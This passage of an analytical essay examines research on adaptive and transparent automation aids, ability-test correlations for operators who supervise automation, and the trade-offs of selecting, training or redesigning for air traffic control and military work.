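| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating events (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

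Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency increased workload and made multitasking and monitoring worse. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. Their averages don't fit this conclusion. With transparent displays, aviators multitasked more efficiently, did slightly better on the warning lights and rated their workload about the same. The researchers also state that opaque displays helped people to anticipate events, but anticipation scores were about twice as high with transparent ones. Only the scores for understanding the situation favour the opaque displays. Unless the published table is wrong, the experiment gives little reason to hide the system's reasoning.

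The evidence for voluntary handoffs is better. Aviators understood the situation better with them and scored much higher on the radio job. The advantage in understanding may come partly from the questions used to measure it. One example was which jobs the system had automated, which is easier to remember for someone who chose the handoffs. The radio result is harder to explain this way. Perhaps a forced handoff in the middle of a message left people without the frequency they needed.

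When the handoffs were voluntary, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues take this as a sign of greater trust. But when an aid aims for a score of only 80%, looking at it less could just as well be a sign of complacency.

All four versions adjusted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether adjustment is better than a fixed aid. The researchers also didn't test whether the results depended on participants' abilities. They corrected their measures of trust for each person's general tendency to trust automation, which makes sense for finding the best system for everyone but removes the kind of difference that someone fitting automation to individuals would want to study.

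The best division of work between a person and the automation might also depend on the situation, such as how busy the person is. If so, that would be a reason for the system to adapt during the job, but the same system could serve everyone.

Such changes can themselves cause problems for an operator who isn't expecting them. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) used workshops with expert controllers to work out what would make an adaptive assistant acceptable. The requirements cover which jobs the assistant may take over, when control may pass between it and the controller, how far ahead it should show what is coming and how selective its explanations should be. The last requirement is also relevant to Gegoff and colleagues' result, because a shorter explanation might help people who can't use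 a full one.

### What separate aids would cost

Even if a future experiment found a convincing crossover between people, the benefit of giving them different aids could still be small. In the earlier invented comparison, low-span operators scored 75 with a recommendation and 70 with highlighting, while high-span operators scored 85 and 88. If the two groups are the same size, giving everyone the recommendation produces an average of 80. Giving each group its better aid raises this to 81.5.

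That assumes nobody gets the wrong aid. If those scores describe people whose true memory ability is below or above the median, a test with a reliability of .80 will put about 15% of them in the wrong group. The average then falls to 80.9, so misclassification removes two-fifths of the gain. If the test put 37.5% of people in the wrong group, the gain would disappear. These figures probably overstate the loss somewhat, because most misclassified people are near the median, where the choice of aid should matter least.

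The remaining gain of 0.9 points would have to justify the test and the added work and risk of having two aids. Instructors would have to teach both, and an operator whose classification changed would need retraining. Habits from the old display could be dangerous on the new one. Someone used to seeing a recommendation at the top of the screen might mistake the first highlighted reading for the aid's preferred answer.

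In aviation and other regulated industries, the organisation would also have to show that each interface is safe, including when the aid fails, and repeat much of this work after major software changes. Testing only one version would be risky, since even a change as small as Saqer's chime and flicker had an effect its designer did not expect.

Handovers between operators would also become more complicated. With two types of display, the outgoing and incoming operators would have different displays in two of the four possible combinations. With three types, they would have different displays in six of nine. An outgoing controller who has been following recommendations might say that they have accepted all but the last one, which would mean little to a colleague whose display only highlights aircraft. The same problem arises when a supervisor looks at an operator's display or two operators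 discuss an emergency by radio. A shared summary screen could help, but the organisation would have to design and test that as well.

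## Pooled correlations and the choice of operators

An organisation that gives everyone the same aid could still use ability tests to decide whom to hire. This requires weaker evidence than giving operators different aids, because the tests only have to predict who will do the job better, not which aid will suit each operator. But they have to predict performance on the part of the job that matters, and well enough to justify the testing.

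### The Air Force's pooled analysis

The US Air Force expects that more of its staff will supervise automated systems, and wanted to know whether those jobs need abilities that its entrance tests don't measure. Brady and colleagues pooled correlations from earlier research between people's traits and their performance. The main analysis included only experiments in which people worked with an automated system or got help from one, so steering a drone by remote control without such help did not count.

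Many papers in this field did not report correlations, because the researchers were mainly interested in something else. Brady and colleagues worked them out from other published statistics or asked for the data. They then averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight. When an experiment had several related measures of performance, they combined its correlations into one. A combined correlation can be higher than any of the correlations that go into it. If a trait correlates .40 with each of two measures, and the measures correlate .50 with each other, the trait correlates .46 with their sum.

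Spatial ability had the highest correlation (.52) with performance alongside automation. The table shows the results for three other traits, and separate results for monitoring tasks, such as vigilance tests, and for multitasking.

| Pooled correlation | With automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Perceived attentional control | .33 | .28 | .16 |
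| Fluid intelligence | No studies found | .40 | .42 |

Some relevant experiments were probably missing from the pool. The listed search terms include "personality", "boredom" and "vigilance", but not working memory or spatial ability, although the researchers also followed up references in related papers. Their reference list contains the gunnery and convoy experiments and some of the air defence research, but not the targeting experiments with cadets and older adults, Jipp's experiments, or the experiment in which robots cornered a truck. The list also omits some works that the text cites, so it is not a reliable guide to what was in the pool.

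Including the truck experiment would lower the pooled correlation because spatial ability had no effect in it. If the pool consisted of five experiments with 30 people each and an average correlation of .52, adding one experiment with 28 people and a correlation of zero would reduce the average to .44.

At least one result looks like a mistake. Boredom proneness correlated .31 with performance, which would mean that people who are easily bored did better. Brady and colleagues explain the result by saying that it is difficult to stay attentive during long periods of monitoring, but that would make easily bored people do worse.

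### What the correlations leave out

Everyone in the main analysis had some automation, so the correlations can't show whether the traits moderate its effect or only predict performance. They also don't show who is misled by wrong advice. Suppose two operators each make 100 decisions with an aid that is right 80 times. The first gets 78 decisions right when the aid is right and 4 when it is wrong, while the second gets 68 and 14. Both score 82, but the first makes 16 errors when the aid is wrong and the second makes only six.

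Brady and colleagues wanted to estimate how traits relate to complacency, workload and situation awareness, but too few studies had measured the same outcomes. The correlation of .52 for spatial ability may partly reflect how well people search video while an aid handles a different task, as in the RoboLeader experiments.

The samples were small. An experiment with 30 people and a correlation of .52 has a 95% confidence interval from about .20 to .74. Pooling narrows the interval, but it can't correct for researchers who reported a trait only when it turned out to matter. For some personality traits, even the pooled correlations were very uncertain. The interval for extraversion ran from −.44 to .36, so outgoing people could be considerably worse or considerably better at working with automation.

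Perhaps the most important gap is the lack of studies of general mental ability or fluid intelligence with automation. Such studies did exist for monitoring and multitasking, and in them fluid intelligence predicted performance better than working memory did. Unsworth's figure of .45 for the correlation between fluid intelligence and a single working memory test allows a rough correction for their overlap. Among people with the same fluid intelligence, working memory would correlate only about .10 with multitasking instead of .27, and .16 with monitoring instead of .31. Among people with the same working memory, fluid intelligence would still correlate .35 with multitasking and .31 with monitoring.

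An employer that already uses a reasoning test would then gain little by adding a working memory test. The best combination of the two would correlate .43 with multitasking, compared with .42 for fluid intelligence alone. Brady and colleagues suggest that working memory might be especially useful for selection. That could also be true when selecting people to work with automation, but finding out would require measuring both abilities in the same people.

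Spatial tests may add more. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) concludes that adding them to tests of general mental ability seems to improve predictions of important military outcomes. The US armed forces already include one, Assembling Objects, in their main entrance test.

### From a correlation to a hiring decision

A correlation of .43 is easier to judge as a set of odds. If test scores and performance follow normal curves and have a correlation of *r*, a person above the median on the test has this chance of being above the median in performance:

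1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

If we plot people's test scores against the part of their performance that the test can't predict, with both in standard units, the points form a circular cloud. The share of people in any wedge from the centre then depends only on the wedge's angle. People above the median on the test fill half the circle, or 180 degrees. Those who are also above the median in performance fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is the correlation, *r*. For a correlation of .43, that angle is about 25.5 degrees, so the wedge is 115.5 degrees, and 64% of people above the median on the test are also above the median in performance.

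The last two columns of the table show how much better than average the people hired would be if an employer took the top half or the top fifth of applicants on the test. The unit is the standard deviation of performance among all applicants.

| Test | Chance that a high scorer performs above the median | Gain from hiring the top half | Gain from hiring the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability (.52) | 67% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
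| Working memory (.43) | 64% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Perceived attentional control (.33) | 61% | 0.26 | 0.46 |

Out of 100 people with above-average working memory, about 36 would perform below the median, compared with 50 if they were chosen by coin toss. An equal share of the low scorers would perform above it. The test is therefore a poor basis for telling any one person that they can't supervise an aid. It is more useful to an employer filling hundreds of posts, because the gains add up and the individual mistakes partly cancel out.

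A stricter cutoff improves the odds. With a correlation of .43, about 74% of people in the top fifth on the working memory test would perform above the median. But the employer needs five suitable applicants for every post, and everyone chosen has to accept. The gains are also calculated relative to hiring at random, whereas an air force or an air traffic control service already screens its applicants, and that screening weakens the correlation among those who are left.

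The correlation for the attentional control questionnaire would probably be lower in a real competition for jobs than in the table. Research participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating, but an applicant who wants the job can easily claim excellent concentration.

### Early training and later work

Air traffic control provides much more evidence on selection. *A meta-analysis on air traffic controllers selection* combined 51 studies with 65,839 people. Cognitive tests correlated .37 on average with success in training, and tests of short-term working memory and visuospatial ability were among those above .30. None of the Big Five personality traits was significantly related to success. The working memory result suggests that the Air Force's pooled figure is at least plausible.

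However, the tests predicted success in initial training much better (.50) than success in on-the-job training (.18). By the same formula, high scorers would have a 67% chance of being above the median in initial training, but only a 56% chance in on-the-job training. Part of the drop may be because the weakest trainees have already left. Instructors' ratings of trainees at work may also be less consistent than examination scores, or the work may require different skills. Most experiments with automated aids resemble initial training, since they give novices an hour or two of practice. Their correlations could easily shrink in the same way on the job.

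The Air Force was also concerned that automation might require new abilities. Controllers whom the FAA, the US aviation regulator, consulted for a 1992 report thought that working with extensive automation would require about the same levels of the same abilities as before. But they had not yet used the equipment, and they may have underestimated how hard it is to monitor an aid that rarely fails. Researchers have yet to agree on the essential abilities even for conventional flying. Huang, Guo and colleagues, in *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, reviewed 93 studies to look for a core set, because they found that nobody had defined one systematically.

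### Testing the job itself

Another option is to test people on the task they will have to take over when the aid fails. Griffiths and colleagues first asked participants to judge whether pairs of aircraft on converging paths would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time and so come into conflict. The participants then supervised automation that did some or all of the conflict detection and resolution in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed, those who had been better at the manual task intervened faster and more accurately.

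This is more relevant than the Air Force's correlations to choosing supervisors, because the outcome was how people handled failures. The link also makes sense, since an operator who can see at a glance that two aircraft will meet is more likely to notice that the automation has done nothing about them. Remembering letters between sums is less directly connected to that judgement.

Even so, manual skill left much of the variation in people's interventions unexplained. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that other cognitive skills may be involved. One candidate is the ability to keep checking aircraft that the automation is supposed to be handling. A manual test doesn't measure this ability because the people taking it have no aid to rely on.

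Some of the unexplained variation may also be chance. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave each person only six automation failures to catch. Suppose that people catch 70% of failures on average, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six failures each, only about 42% of the variation in their scores would reflect real differences, so even a perfect test could explain no more than that. The same limit would apply to the 2024 experiment if it had as few failures.

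The 2025 experiment also began with a manual test, in which people judged 560 pairs of aircraft for 3.5 seconds each. It took an hour, about as long as three full-length span tests. Participants did it before any training in the simulator, so an employer could give such a test to applicants with no experience. But unlike a span or reasoning test, which could serve for many jobs, a test this specific is useful for only one kind of job and might need replacing if the work changed.

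Research on hiring in general shows no clear advantage for either work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, or tests of general mental ability. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of evidence and estimated that work samples correlate .33 with later job performance, compared with .31 for general mental ability. Those averages cover many ordinary jobs, few of which involve taking over from a machine at short notice.

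Brady and colleagues propose a general test of multitasking or monitoring as a middle option. In one such test, SynWin, people search their memory, do arithmetic, watch a display and listen for sounds at the same time. These tests resemble the work of supervising an aid without being specific to one aid, but Brady and colleagues found little research comparing scores on them with performance alongside automation.

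Selecting people only for manual skill carries a risk. In the air defence research, Saqer and Parasuraman found that the more skilled operators were more inclined to neglect a useful aid. An employer could guard against this by giving applicants a short trial of the whole job, with an aid that is usually right and sometimes wrong, and scoring them both when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Whom a test would exclude

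A cutoff on a working memory test would exclude many older people. Leidheiser's students averaged 15 points more on operation span than the older adults. If both groups' scores had a standard deviation of 14, a cutoff at the students' average would admit half of the students and only about one in seven of the older adults. Yet the older adults chose targets about as accurately as the students when they had twice as long. The cutoff might be defensible in a job where every decision must take less than ten seconds, but it would exclude capable people from jobs that allow more time.

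Spatial tests raise a similar problem for women, but the National Research Council notes that sex differences vary with how researchers measure spatial ability. In a 1995 pooled analysis, Daniel Voyer and colleagues found that men's average advantage was 0.56 standard deviations for mental rotation and 0.19 for spatial visualisation, which involves multi-step problems such as picturing how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. If half of men pass, about 29% of women would pass a mental rotation test and 42% would pass a spatial visualisation test.

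US regulators generally treat a pass rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the test is relevant to the job. In this example, the rotation test would fall well short of four-fifths, while the visualisation test would meet it. Relevance could be hard to show for the rotation test, because cube comparison scores in the convoy experiment did not predict how many threats people found or how well they understood the situation.

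Even a test that is equally accurate for men and women can exclude more women than their performance would justify. Suppose that rotation scores correlate .52 with performance and that men and women with the same score perform equally well. If women average 0.56 standard deviations lower on the test, their average performance would be only about 0.29 standard deviations lower. With a cutoff that half of the men pass, about 29% of women would pass if selected on the test, compared with about 39% if selected on performance itself. Employers would reduce this loss by combining the spatial score with a job trial in an overall assessment instead of using a strict cutoff.

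### Hiring, training and redesign

Selection doesn't help people who already work with the aid, but training could. The link between manual skill and catching failures is a reason for more practice at the manual task, though it doesn't prove that practice would work. People who were good at judging conflicts may also have been more attentive or better at reasoning, which an hour of extra practice wouldn't necessarily change. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group extra training in detecting conflicts and comparing how many failures each half catches. Operators would also need to keep practising, since their skill is likely to fade when the automation does the task for them.

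The design of the aid matters too. In the 2025 experiment, Griffiths and colleagues randomly assigned 204 students to one of two aids. One resolved conflicts by itself, sending an aircraft to a new altitude. The other highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to decide whether they would conflict. Both aids dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts. When an aid missed a conflict, students with the highlighting aid resolved it faster. These students had been judging conflicts throughout, which may have kept them in practice or made them quicker to notice a pair that the aid had failed to highlight.

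The improvement did not require testing anyone's ability. Such an aid usually gives the operator more work while the automation is functioning, so it suits jobs in which a slow response to a failure is more dangerous than the extra work.

The same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about adjusting automation to operators' ratings of their trust and workload. People resolved more of the missed conflicts after their trust had risen above their own average, and fewer after their workload had. In the group's earlier experiment, higher trust went with slower responses and workload made no difference. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because one experiment found effects on accuracy and the other on speed, but only the earlier one gives some support for reducing automation whenever trust rises.

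Whether selection improves error detection more than redesign depends partly on how well a test predicts the share of errors an operator catches, which it may predict much less well than overall performance. Suppose operators catch 60% of an aid's errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and a test correlates .30 with how many they catch. Hiring only the top-scoring fifth of applicants would raise the average to about 66%. A clearer display that raised everyone's rate by six points would do as much, and it would help current staff as well as new hires.

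An employer that intends to do both should change the display first. If the new display removed much of the low scorers' disadvantage, selecting on a test that worked with the old display might exclude people who would now do well.
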